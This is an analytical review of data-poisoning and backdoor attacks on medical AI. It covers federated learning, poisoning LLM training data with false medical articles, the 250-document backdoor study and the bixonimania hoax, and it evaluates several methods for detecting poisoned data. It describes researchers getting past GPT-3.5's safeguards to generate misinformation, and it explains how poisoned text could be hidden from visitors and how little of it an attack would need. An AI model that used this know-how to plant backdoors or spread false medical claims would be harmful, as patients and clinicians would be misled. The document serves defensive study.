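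The signatures on versions 2 and 3 remain mathematically valid after the recall, so an intruder could reinstall version 3 and it would pass verification. The hospital therefore needs a list of withdrawn models, and its servers must check that list as well as verify the signature.

### False data with a valid signature

As with checksums, an insider who tampers with the data before the first signature can defeat the scheme. Signing earlier, ideally on the scanner itself, leaves less time for tampering but can't protect against a contractor who signs false diagnoses.

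A dishonest annotation vendor with a valid key could have signed the 48 false truck labels, and every later check would have passed. Dahme counts a compromised annotation vendor among the possible attackers, so it is too strong to conclude, as Dahme does, that the only reliable defences are those that remove trust in unsigned files. The signature would identify the vendor afterwards, which may deter some people, but someone would still have to find the false labels by re-reading a sample of the recordings or noticing that the model no longer recognised trucks.

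A stolen private key lets an outsider sign as the owner. Sigstore limits this risk with certificates that expire quickly and are tied to an account, such as a work e-mail address. Someone who takes over the account can still sign, but the real owner can check the public log for signatures they didn't make. Requiring a second person to sign each dataset and model would force the attacker to compromise two accounts.

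CoSAI cites the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, as an example of leaked signing keys. The attack is better known as a case in which intruders altered the company's network-management software during the build, and the company's normal release process then signed it. An attacker who controls a training server could produce a backdoored model with a valid signature in the same way.

### Federated learning

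In federated learning, a coordinator combines the hospitals' updated model weights and sends the result back for another round of training. The coordinator doesn't have the images, so it can't recheck a suspicious label or look for a trigger.

*Secure yet fragile* (Fime, Samiha and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoors in a federation of five simulated hospitals, using three public sets of small medical images and four ways of combining the hospitals' model updates. FedAvg takes a weighted average of the model weights. FedProx does the same but discourages each hospital's model from moving far from the shared one. In FedBN, each hospital keeps its own version of some of the layers that standardise the data, and in FedPer it keeps its own final classification layer. All four are meant to cope with differences between hospitals, and none is designed to resist an attacker.

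Each cell below lists clean-image accuracy without and with the attack, then the attack success rate, all for the setting labelled "strong".

| Method | CT images of organs | Bowel tissue slides | Kidney cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 90.1% → 33.2%; 70.8% | 84.7% → 18.7%; 99.9% | 59.0% → 32.1%; 100% |
| FedProx | 76.1% → 60.7%; 45.7% | 75.5% → 76.1%; 53.6% | 46.0% → 43.8%; 99.98% |
| FedBN | 72.9% → 44.7%; 47.9% | 72.9% → 41.5%; 61.0% | 41.7% → 41.3%; 99.7% |
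| FedPer | 40.8% → 32.7%; 0% | 75.8% → 83.0%; 11.4% | 46.0% → 32.1%; 100% |

Many of these attacks would be noticed. FedAvg's accuracy on tissue slides fell by 66 percentage points, which any validation would reveal. On kidney cells, FedAvg and FedPer ended with the same accuracy and a 100% attack success rate, which would also happen if both models gave every image the same label. FedProx's result on tissue slides is more worrying because the trigger worked more than half the time and accuracy on clean images didn't fall.

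The results don't support a ranking of the four methods. Fime and colleagues don't specify the trigger or the number of malicious hospitals in this test. FedPer's 0% on CT images is less impressive given that the model was right only 40.8% of the time even without an attack. Its 100% on kidney cells is hard to explain. The paper says the image encoder is frozen and the final layer never leaves the hospital, so poisoning at one hospital shouldn't have affected the others.

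Signatures can make hospitals more accountable in federated training. Before training, each hospital could sign the Merkle root of its local dataset and send only the signed root to the coordinator. The hospital would then sign every model update together with that root. If investigators later suspected a hospital, they could visit and check whether its images and labels matched the root. A match wouldn't show that the labels were correct or that the hospital had computed its update from those images. Investigators could rerun a training round on site and look for a large discrepancy from the signed update, though they shouldn't expect an exact match.

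Robust aggregation limits the influence of unusual updates. If four hospitals propose 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 and 5.00 for the same weight, the average is about 1.41 but the median is 0.215, so the extreme value has almost no effect if the coordinator uses the median. If the attacker proposes 0.24 instead of 5.00, the coordinator has no reason to suspect it.

Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, observed both effects in a model that turns brain MRI scans into artificial CT scans for planning radiotherapy. Four centres trained the model, and the researchers added noise to one centre's data at a time. When they replaced all the images at the largest training centre with noise, the average error at another centre rose from 87 to 765 Hounsfield units, the scale for CT density. Using the median of the centres'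 updates kept the error there at 85, but at a third centre it was still about 30 units higher than without poisoning. With only 10% noise, the median did not consistently help, probably because the poisoned updates looked like ordinary differences between scanners. The attack degraded the model in general and wasn't a backdoor.

Krum, another robust method, selects the update closest to its neighbours. In a non-medical test reported in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), the backdoor success rate was 94.9% with FedAvg, 49.8% with the median and 6.4% with Krum. However, *Bypassing Krum* (2026) reports that an attack adapted to Krum's selection rule almost always succeeded. Krum also needs more participants than the four centres in the radiotherapy study, and it could reject an honest hospital whose patients differ from those at the other hospitals.

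Privacy protection can interfere with these defences. Secure aggregation encrypts the updates so that the coordinator sees only their sum, which makes it harder to work out whose scans a hospital used. But it also hides the individual values that the median and Krum need, and it doesn't stop poisoning. Raggio and colleagues tested secure aggregation and the median separately. Hospitals that want both would need a more complex protocol that can compare updates without revealing them.

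## False medical text in a language model's training data

Large language models write text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. They learn from huge collections of text, much of it copied from websites. Crawlers copy web pages that nobody has signed, so anyone who can publish online can add to the training data. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how little false medical text could make a model's output more harmful. They simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources.

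### Medical text in The Pile

Alber and colleagues searched The Pile for exact matches to a list of medical concepts. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure appeared most often, and the names of specific medicines were among the rarest. Most matches came from PubMed Central and PubMed Abstracts, two collections of biomedical papers overseen by the US National Library of Medicine. Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, also contributed a significant share.

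The team then considered which of The Pile's 22 sources an attacker could write to if someone rebuilt the dataset today. They classed seven as vulnerable: Common Crawl, OpenWebText, GitHub, Stack Exchange, Hacker News and two collections of user-supplied subtitles. According to the company AMPLYFI's summary of the study, 27.4% of the medical concepts came from these sources.

That percentage depends on debatable decisions about which sources count as stable. Wikipedia counts as stable because volunteers remove vandalism, but Carlini and colleagues pointed out that a well-timed edit can enter a snapshot before it is removed. The PubMed collections also count as stable, but peer review didn't stop the 125 studies built on the Kaggle stroke and diabetes tables.

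### Fifty thousand false articles

A team led by the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann at the hospital system NYU Langone bypassed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and used it to write 50,000 false articles for less than $100. The articles, which averaged 600 tokens, imitated research papers and gave advice that contradicted accepted practice. NYU Langone mentions a fabricated study on the safety of opening the skull without anaesthesia. An attacker could hide such text in a web page's code, where visitors would not see it but a crawler would copy it.

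The researchers changed the program that feeds text to the model so that it drew a set share from the false articles. They trained one clean model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network, also called weights) and six poisoned versions in which 0.5% or 1% of the text was false. They trained each of these models on 31.4 billion tokens. They also trained models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens, with poisoning rates as low as 0.001%. The poisoned models were small and trained from scratch, and GPT-4 was part of the defence. NYU Langone's account, which describes the team injecting misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, contradicts the paper's methods.

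For the larger model, 0.001% of the training text is about 1.05 million tokens, or about 1,750 articles of average length. At the team's prices, an attacker could generate that many articles for under $4.

### Harm that the benchmarks missed

This attack needs no trigger, so anyone who asks about an affected topic may get a harmful answer. To measure the effect, the researchers gave each model the start of a passage, such as a medical term followed by "treatment" or "risks", and had it write at least 30 more tokens. Reviewers then judged whether hundreds of passages from the clean and poisoned models were harmful. Even the 0.001% rate produced a statistically significant increase in harmful passages.

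All of these models only continue a text. Developers of medical chatbots train such models further to answer questions and follow instructions, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage would survive that training.

The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on standard benchmarks, which were two general language tests and several sets of medical questions. One of these sets was the English test set of MedQA, which has 1,273 questions from medical board exams. As with Dahme's mislabelled trucks, errors confined to a rare topic would hardly lower the overall score. Even a loss of one percentage point would be less than the random error in a score on the MedQA set.

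Multiple-choice tests also fail to measure some of the harm. The researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to the listed answers, so dangerous advice that isn't on the list can't affect the score. Another possible explanation is that models this small probably do little better than guessing on medical exams, so poisoning could hardly lower their scores.

Three common remedies did not significantly reduce the harmful output. The team separately tried adding an instruction to follow evidence-based medicine, placing the most relevant of 23.5 million PubMed abstracts before the prompt, and training a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. Alber and colleagues caution that results might differ for models trained to follow instructions, which could make better use of the first two remedies.

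### Screening answers with a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues' own defence screens what a model writes and leaves the model unchanged. It relies on a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of facts in the form of triplets, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache". The team chose a graph called BIOS, compiled by an algorithm from PubMed papers. After they removed synonyms, it had 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets. The screening works as follows:

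1. GPT-4 extracts the medical claims from a passage and rewrites them as triplets.
2. MedCPT, a model trained on PubMed searches, converts each part of a triplet into a list of 768 numbers. The program looks for the concepts and relationships in the graph with the most similar numbers, so "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". If there is an exact match, it discards the looser ones.
3. The program checks whether the graph contains the matched triplet. If not, it flags the claim as possible misinformation.
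4. If the original claim was negative, the program reverses the result.

For the claim "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke", the closest match is "aspirin, may treat, hemorrhagic stroke". The graph has no such triplet, so the initial result is "false". The program then reverses it to "true", which is correct.

The screening caught 91.9% of harmful passages (its recall, or sensitivity), with a precision of 80.3%. The F1 score combines the two:

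F1 = 2 × 0.803 × 0.919 / (0.803 + 0.919) = 0.857

These scores give little information about how often the program flags harmless text. The paper also reports an overall accuracy of 78.1%, which is consistent with these scores only if about 71% of the test passages were harmful. The table shows the implied results for 1,000 passages, and what they would be if only 5% were harmful and the error rates stayed the same.

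| | Mix implied by the published scores | If 5% were harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages | 714 | 50 |
| Harmful passages flagged | 656 | 46 |
| Harmless passages | 286 | 950 |
| Harmless passages flagged | 161 | 535 |
| Share of flagged passages that are harmful | 80% | 8% |

By this calculation, the program wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless passages. A hospital that used it on a mostly sound model would have to review hundreds of false alarms to find a few dozen real errors.

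### True statements that the graph lacks

Some false alarms are unavoidable because the program can confirm only statements that match the graph. If regulators approved a lung cancer drug last month, the correct statement that it treats lung cancer would have no matching triplet, and the program would flag it. The team got an F1 score of 0.993 in an idealised test with ready-made triplets, but that test could not produce this kind of false alarm because its true statements all came from the graph.

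In a trial with another database, the UMLS Metathesaurus, as the reference, the program recognised only about 11% of the true, harmless relationships because of gaps in the database. The Metathesaurus links terms from more than 200 medical vocabularies but contains few other relationships. For example, it has no path from appendicitis to appendectomy.

Reversing the result for negative claims can cause the opposite error. If a poisoned model writes that the new drug does *not* treat lung cancer, the program finds no triplet linking the two, reverses "false" to "true" and accepts the false claim.

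More frequent updates would reduce both errors, but an algorithm that takes its facts from published papers could also import a false finding. These triplets also leave out doses, so a claim recommending the right drug at ten times the safe dose might pass. When a claim about a recent treatment has no matching triplet, asking for a source would be safer than treating the absence as evidence of misinformation.

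### The 250-document experiment

Alber and colleagues measured false text as a percentage of the training data, as most earlier poisoning studies did. If the required percentage stays the same, an attacker needs more false documents as the training set grows. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

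The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model's training set had 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each training set. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, for a total of 72.

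The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high for gibberish, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but with 250 the attack succeeded at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model, but the attack was no less effective there.

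The team then tried other behaviours and stages of training.

| Behaviour after the trigger | Models | Stage | What the team varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Four sizes, 600 million to 13 billion parameters | Training from scratch | Model size and amount of clean text |
| Switching from English to German | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | Resumed from a half-trained model | Poisoning rate, 0.1% to 5% |
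| Complying with harmful requests | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Fine-tuning | Clean samples, from 1,000 to 100,000 for Llama |

In all three cases, the number of poisoned samples predicted success far better than their share of the data. But the German backdoor needed more samples when many of them fell in the same training batch, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive the safety training that chatbots receive later.

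### Number or share

A trigger phrase can be a string that never occurs in ordinary text. Adding clean documents then gives the model no examples that contradict the backdoor, which may be why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data.

False medical claims face more competition from accurate text. The Pile contains a great deal of it about blood pressure, and a larger collection would probably contain more. An attacker spreading a false claim about blood pressure might therefore have to add more false articles as the collection grew. Rarely mentioned medicines would be easier targets. This is only a hypothesis, because Souly and colleagues planted no false facts, and Alber and colleagues didn't keep the number of false articles fixed while enlarging the dataset.

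If the attack depends on the number of false articles, the 1,750 that affected the 4-billion-parameter model might also be enough for a model trained on, say, 10 trillion tokens. If it depends on their share of the training data, an attacker would need about 167,000. Generating that many would cost a few hundred dollars at the team's prices, so money would hardly be an obstacle. The attacker would still have to get the articles into the crawl and past the developer's filters.

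Abtahi and colleagues claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health care AI system whatever the size of its dataset. The experiments by Souly and colleagues support a narrower claim, about simple triggered behaviours in language models. Even for these behaviours, 100 documents were not enough when the models were trained from scratch. The fine-tuning tests are closer to how a hospital would adapt an existing model, but the planted behaviour was compliance with harmful requests, not a wrong diagnosis.

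These studies don't establish the claim for medical images. A proper test would keep the number of poisoned images fixed while increasing the number of clean ones. Carlini and colleagues attacked an image-text model at only one dataset size. Dahme's false truck labels came from sound recordings and made up a large share of their class, so the result could be due to either their share or their number.

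For many hospitals, the distinction between the number and the share of poisoned images matters little in practice. In a training set of 5,000 X-rays, 250 poisoned images are 5% of the total, which is large by either measure. The distinction matters more for foundation models trained on millions of images.

### An invented disease

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which screen light supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted without peer review. They wrote in one preprint that the entire paper was made up, and thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise in the acknowledgements.

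Chatbots soon treated bixonimania as real. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024. Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some questions named the disease, while others only described discoloured eyelids. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that when she described symptoms, the chatbot suggested bixonimania only after ruling out more common explanations such as allergies.

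She attributes the answers mainly to training data from Common Crawl but also mentions that chatbots take in live information from the internet. She describes no test that would show which source produced an answer. The dates suggest that at least one answer came from live search. Kumar (2026), in *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot*, dates Copilot's reply to 13 April 2024. The first blog post had appeared only about four weeks earlier, and the first preprint came out on 26 April, so neither preprint can explain the reply. Four weeks is very little time for a company to collect a blog post, train a model on it and release the model, while a search engine could have found the post within days.

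Kumar, a hospital physician, also writes that many chatbots gave corrected answers immediately after *Nature* reported the hoax on 7 April 2026. This again suggests that they were using live search, although the companies could have added a correction by hand.

Some answers may have come from neither source. A chatbot asked about an unfamiliar disease may make up a plausible reply, and Copilot's quoted sentence contains no detail about bixonimania beyond its name. Gemini's answer mentions blue light, which is harder to explain as invention unless the question also mentioned it.

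The evidence for ChatGPT is no clearer. Columbia Journalism Review reports that chatbots are inconsistent about when they search the web, so the answer alone doesn't show whether one searched. Researchers could repeat the questions with web search switched off, using one model whose training data ended before March 2024 and another whose data ended later. Bixonimania is good evidence that chatbots repeat false medical text, but without such a test it isn't a confirmed case of training-data poisoning.

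If a chatbot's false text came through web search, the hospital could restrict the chatbot to approved sources, but if it came from the training data, someone would have to retrain or replace the model. Safety filters may not help much in either case. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues that tested 20 language models with 3.4 million prompts. The filters could not reliably distinguish true claims from fabricated ones written in familiar clinical language.

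### Why the checksums still match

A checksum would not have revealed the bixonimania posts or the kind of attack that Alber and colleagues simulated, because the false text, as with a poisoned Wikipedia snapshot, is already in the file when the curator computes the first hash. Checksums are more useful against the weight edits that Han and colleagues made, because those alter a finished file.

In the experiment, The Pile's files stayed the same because the false articles entered through the program that loaded the text. A recorded hash of that program would have revealed the change, but an attacker who publishes false web pages doesn't need to alter any program.

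Once someone had discovered a fraudulent website, provenance records would help them find its other pages in the collection by web address. Discovering the site is harder. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a 2026 review, calls comprehensive screening by experts impractical and prohibitively expensive.

Developers could reduce the work by screening medical text only from websites where anyone can publish, but false claims also appear in journals. The peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published a paper that cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. The journal retracted the paper in March 2026, but a training dataset built before then could have included it as peer-reviewed research.

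## Finding poisoned images in the training set of a pneumonia classifier

Labelled images are easier to screen than web text. A data team can train a model on the suspect images and compare the activations each image produces. A poisoned image and a clean one may both be labelled "normal", but the network uses different features to predict that label, and the activations can show the difference. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested two methods based on this idea, separately and together, on small chest X-rays and everyday photographs.

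### The planted backdoor

The X-rays came from PneumoniaMNIST, a public dataset with 4,708 training images of 28×28 pixels, labelled "pneumonia" or "normal". The photographs came from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes of equal size, such as deer and trucks. Tamang painted a white 3×3-pixel square near the bottom-right corner of some images and changed their labels to a target class. For the X-rays the target was "normal", so the model learned to classify pneumonia X-rays as normal whenever the square was present.

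At poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, the attack altered 47, 235 and 471 X-rays. Tamang trained a small network five times for each setting, with different random seeds, and also trained it on unaltered data as a control.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 0% | 2.9% | 86.6% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 1% | 98.9% | 86.9% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 5% | 99.9% | 86.2% |
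| PneumoniaMNIST | 10% | 100.0% | 75.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 3.9% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 91.7% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.5% | 76.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 97.2% | 76.2% |

Forty-seven altered X-rays were enough to install the backdoor without lowering accuracy on ordinary images. (The 2.9% in the control row is the model's ordinary rate of calling pneumonia "normal".)

The drop to 75.6% comes mostly from one failed run, which reached only 46.8%. A model that called every image "pneumonia" would have scored higher, at 64.2% by Tamang's figure. The other four runs averaged 82.8%, still about four points below the control. The failed run may not have converged, but Tamang did not inspect the training curves and does not settle on a cause.

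### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced the first of the two ideas, a few days before the second. A network that has learned a trigger responds to it strongly, because the trigger alone determines the label. Its responses to the poisoned images in a class are therefore some distance from its responses to the clean ones, and responses across the class vary most along the line between the two groups.

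The method finds that line and measures how far along it each image lies. For an image *i* in class *c*, let *a*<sub>i</sub> be its list of activations and *ā*<sub>c</sub> the average list for the class. Let *v*<sub>c</sub> be the direction, one unit long, in which the activations vary most around that average. (In matrix terms, it is the top right singular vector of the centred activations.) The image's score is its squared projection onto that direction:

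*s*<sub>i</sub> = ((*a*<sub>i</sub> − *ā*<sub>c</sub>) · *v*<sub>c</sub>)²

Suppose ten X-rays carry the label "normal" and the network has only two activations.

| Images | Activation A | Activation B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 clean | 2 | 4 for half of them, 6 for the rest |
| 2 poisoned | 12 | 4 for one, 6 for the other |

Activation A averages 4 and activation B averages 5. A varies far more than B, so *v*<sub>c</sub> points along A. The clean images lie 2 below A's average and score 2² = 4, while the poisoned ones lie 8 above it and score 8² = 64.

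The 2018 algorithm deletes the highest-scoring images and retrains the model. In one CIFAR-10 test, Tran and colleagues added 500 marked pictures of another object to the 5,000 in the class "bird". The algorithm deleted all but seven of the marked pictures, and after retraining the attack success rate fell from 89.8% to 1.5%, close to the 1.2% for a model trained on clean data. The same calculation on raw pixels didn't work, so the defender has to train a model on the suspect data first.

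The defender also has to guess the maximum number of poisoned images. The algorithm deletes 1.5 times that number from every class, because the target class is unknown. If the guess is 500, it would delete 7,500 of the 50,500 images to catch at most 500 poisoned ones.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reduced the same activations to ten numbers per image, then split each class in two with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around centres. In their tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the method put poisoned and clean examples in different groups more than 99% of the time.

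K-means always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so the defender needs a rule for deciding when a group is suspicious. Tamang's rule uses size. If the smaller group has *m* of the class's *n* images, the program flags that group only when:

*m*/*n* ≤ 0.35

In the example with ten X-rays, k-means would separate the two poisoned images from the other eight. Their group is 20% of the class, so the program would flag it. A clean class should split more evenly, so the program would not flag either group.

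Chen and colleagues also tried a size rule but preferred a check that requires more computation. They trained a new model without the suspicious group of images, then had it classify that group. The new model mostly gave clean images their existing labels, but it mostly assigned poisoned images to their original class because it had never learned the trigger. The team also arranged each group's images in a mosaic for human reviewers. One mosaic showed rows of stop signs with a sticky note on them, all labelled as speed limits.

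### What the two methods found

Tamang replaced each spectral score with the image's percentile rank within its class, from 0 to 1, and averaged that rank with the clustering flag, which is 1 for a flagged image and 0 for any other:

combined score = ½ × rank + ½ × flag

The table gives the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The "best possible" column was calculated from the image counts, not taken from Tamang's paper.

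| Dataset, poisoning rate | Poisoned share of target class | Spectral AUROC | Best possible spectral AUROC | Poisoned images flagged by clustering | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST, 1% | 3.7% | 0.986 | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 5% | 16.2% | 0.940 | 0.941 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 10% | 28.0% | 0.894 | 0.900 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9.1% | 0.934 | 0.959 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
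| CIFAR-10, 5% | 33.3% | 0.811 | 0.851 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 50.0% | 0.545 | 0.778 | 0% | 0.545 |

At 10% poisoning, clustering flagged between 466 and 471 of the 471 poisoned X-rays in every run, including the one with the failed model, and it flagged no clean ones.

The spectral method appears to weaken as the poisoning rate rises, but on the X-rays this comes almost entirely from the percentile ranks. Some images in the clean pneumonia class must rank near the top of that class, whatever their scores. At 10%, a perfect method would put the 471 poisoned images in the top 28% of the "normal" class, at an average rank of 0.86. They would outrank all 1,214 clean images in that class but only about 86% of the 3,023 in the other:

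(1,214 + 0.86 × 3,023) / 4,237 = 0.900

The measured 0.894 is nearly that good. Tamang correctly concludes that the combined score improves on the spectral method alone, but the improvement comes from the clustering flag, which reveals the class under attack. The paper doesn't establish that combining the methods is better than clustering alone.

Tamang also tried flagging an image only if clustering flagged it and its spectral rank was in the top 10% of its class. In one run with 235 poisoned X-rays, clustering alone found all of them with no false alarms. The combined rule found 145, about the most it could, because it could flag only a tenth of the class's 1,449 images.

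### When half the class is poisoned

Clustering and the spectral method both failed on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%. The backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered images, but clustering flagged none of the 50,000 training images in any of the five runs. The spectral method performed close to chance. The combined score was no better, because without any flags it was just half the spectral rank.

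The size rule may explain why clustering failed. Let *q* be the target class's original share of the dataset and *p* the poisoning rate. The attacker takes images from other classes, so the target class grows to *q* + *p*, and the poisoned share of it is:

*p* / (*q* + *p*)

For the X-rays, this is 0.10 / (0.258 + 0.10), or about 28%, which is below the 35% cut-off. For CIFAR-10, it is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.10), or 50%. If k-means separated the poisoned photographs from the clean ones, the smaller group was about half the class, so it was too large for the rule to flag.

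This explanation fits the results from both datasets, but it is unconfirmed because Tamang did not look at the groups that k-means formed in the failed runs. If it is right, clustering should fail above a poisoning rate of about 5.4% on CIFAR-10 and about 13.9% on PneumoniaMNIST. The CIFAR-10 runs at 5% were just below this limit.

The spectral method has no such cut-off, and Tamang does not explain why it failed. One possible reason is that at least half of the class was poisoned, since the proof by Tran and colleagues assumes less than half. If the earlier example had eight poisoned X-rays instead of two, the average for activation A would be 7. The clean images would lie 5 below it and the poisoned ones 5 above, so every image would score 25. Nobody has checked whether this happened in the CIFAR-10 runs, but plotting the projections before squaring them would be a simple test.

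An attacker doesn't need so many poisoned images to install a backdoor, but might add them to evade detection. On CIFAR-10, this doubled the target class from 5,000 images to 10,000. A hospital that knows roughly how many normal X-rays it collected would notice a similar increase by counting labels. A team using a dataset of unknown origin might not know how many to expect. A few dozen images from a trusted source would help that team identify the unpoisoned group, because they should fall into it whatever its size.

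### False alarms on clean data

Clustering raised no false alarms in the five runs on clean X-rays. On clean CIFAR-10 data, it flagged nothing in three runs but 1,731 images (3.5%) in the fourth and 1,499 (3.0%) in the fifth. Only the random seed differed between these runs, and Tamang has no explanation for the false alarms.

The counts equal 34.6% and 30.0% of a 5,000-image class, as one would expect if a single clean class had split unevenly enough for its smaller part to fall under the 35% cut-off. Chen and colleagues saw clean classes split as unevenly as 70 to 30, and Tamang's rule would have flagged the smaller part of those too.

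In a hospital's collection of 100,000 X-rays, a false-alarm rate of 3.0% to 3.5% would mean that 3,000 to 3,500 clean images were flagged. A radiologist spending one minute on each would need 50 to 58 hours to review them. If the collection also contained 300 poisoned images and the program caught them all, about one in twelve flagged images would be poisoned.

The true number of wrongly flagged images could be much larger because a pneumonia dataset has only two classes, whereas each CIFAR-10 class is a tenth of the dataset. With PneumoniaMNIST's proportions, the hospital would have about 25,800 normal X-rays and 74,200 with pneumonia. If 34.6% of one class were wrongly flagged, that would be about 8,900 normal X-rays or 25,700 with pneumonia. The five clean X-ray runs are reassuring, but there is about a 24% chance that five runs would miss a fault affecting one run in four.

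Deleting flagged images without reviewing them could also harm the model. A clean class may split unevenly because of a real difference between images, such as some X-rays being taken at the bedside with a portable machine. A model trained without those X-rays might do worse on the sickest patients.

Repeating the training with other seeds would probably remove many false alarms. Keeping only images flagged in at least three of Tamang's five runs would have removed every clean image and kept nearly all the poisoned ones. The retraining check that Chen and colleagues preferred might also show that a flagged group is clean. It doesn't depend on the group's size, so it might also have caught the CIFAR-10 attack, but Tamang tested neither this check nor filtering across runs.

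### Too few poisoned images

The older methods can also fail when only a small share of the images is poisoned. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) used a single altered pixel as the trigger on CIFAR-10. They removed the images that each method flagged as suspicious, retrained the model and measured how often the attack still worked.

| Poisoned images added to a class of 5,000 | No defence | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
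|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, both older methods left the model worse than no defence would have, because they deleted mostly clean images. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) likewise notes that a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 leaves poisoned and clean activations poorly separated.

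The spectral method fails here because clean images can differ from each other in some other way by more than the trigger changes the poisoned ones. In the example with ten X-rays, suppose activation B reflected exposure and ranged 20 above and below its average, instead of 1. B would then be the direction of greatest variation, and the scores would measure exposure.

SPECTRE first estimates the average and spread of the clean images' activations, using statistics that a minority of outliers can't distort much. It then rescales the activations so that clean images vary about equally in every direction, which makes the poisoned ones stand out. In a clean-label test, SPECTRE removed all 62 poisoned images, while the spectral method removed none and clustering removed five. Like the original spectral method, it needs an estimate of how many images are poisoned.

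A newer comparison is less favourable to SPECTRE. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, tested nine detectors against up to twelve attacks on three sets of small photographs. Although they gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned images, it found an average of only 86%, 66% and 66% of those images in the three sets. Their own method, SCR, found more than 99.5% in each set, with average false-alarm rates below 2%.

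SCR needs 30 trusted images per class. It reconstructs each suspect image's activations as a mixture of the trusted images' activations and looks for a leftover deviation that many images share. Before flagging anything, it checks whether one class's deviation stands out from the others. When Yang and colleagues removed this check, false alarms rose to between 47% and 63%.

With SCR's default settings, that check can never flag an image in a dataset with only two classes, such as pneumonia and normal X-rays, however badly the dataset is poisoned. A class's value has to exceed the median by more than ten times the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from the median. With only two values, the median lies halfway between them, so each is exactly one deviation away.

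Unequal class sizes, which are common in medicine, also make poisoned images harder to find. In a screening programme where 95% of X-rays are normal, if 1% of the training images were poisoned and labelled "normal", they would make up only about 1% of that class. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, moved marked CIFAR-10 images from small classes into a large one. When the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, the spectral method found 55.6% of the moved images and clustering found 56.1%. When it was 100 times the size, the spectral method found 29.7% and clustering found 39.2%.

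Lin and colleagues' method, RPP, tests each image separately by adding random noise and measuring how much the model's predicted probabilities change. A strong trigger tends to hold the prediction steady. At the 100-to-1 ratio, RPP found every image with the simple patch trigger but wrongly flagged 9.2% of the clean ones, which would be about 9,200 of 100,000 clean images. For nine other triggers, it found between 52% and 80% of the poisoned images.

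### From thumbnails to hospital X-rays

None of these experiments used full-size medical images. Searches as of December 2026 found no test of spectral signatures or activation clustering on such images, although one may exist. *Explainability Matters* (2021), which comes closest to the medical setting, studies backdoors in chest X-ray models and compares heat maps of the regions that influence a diagnosis with and without the trigger.

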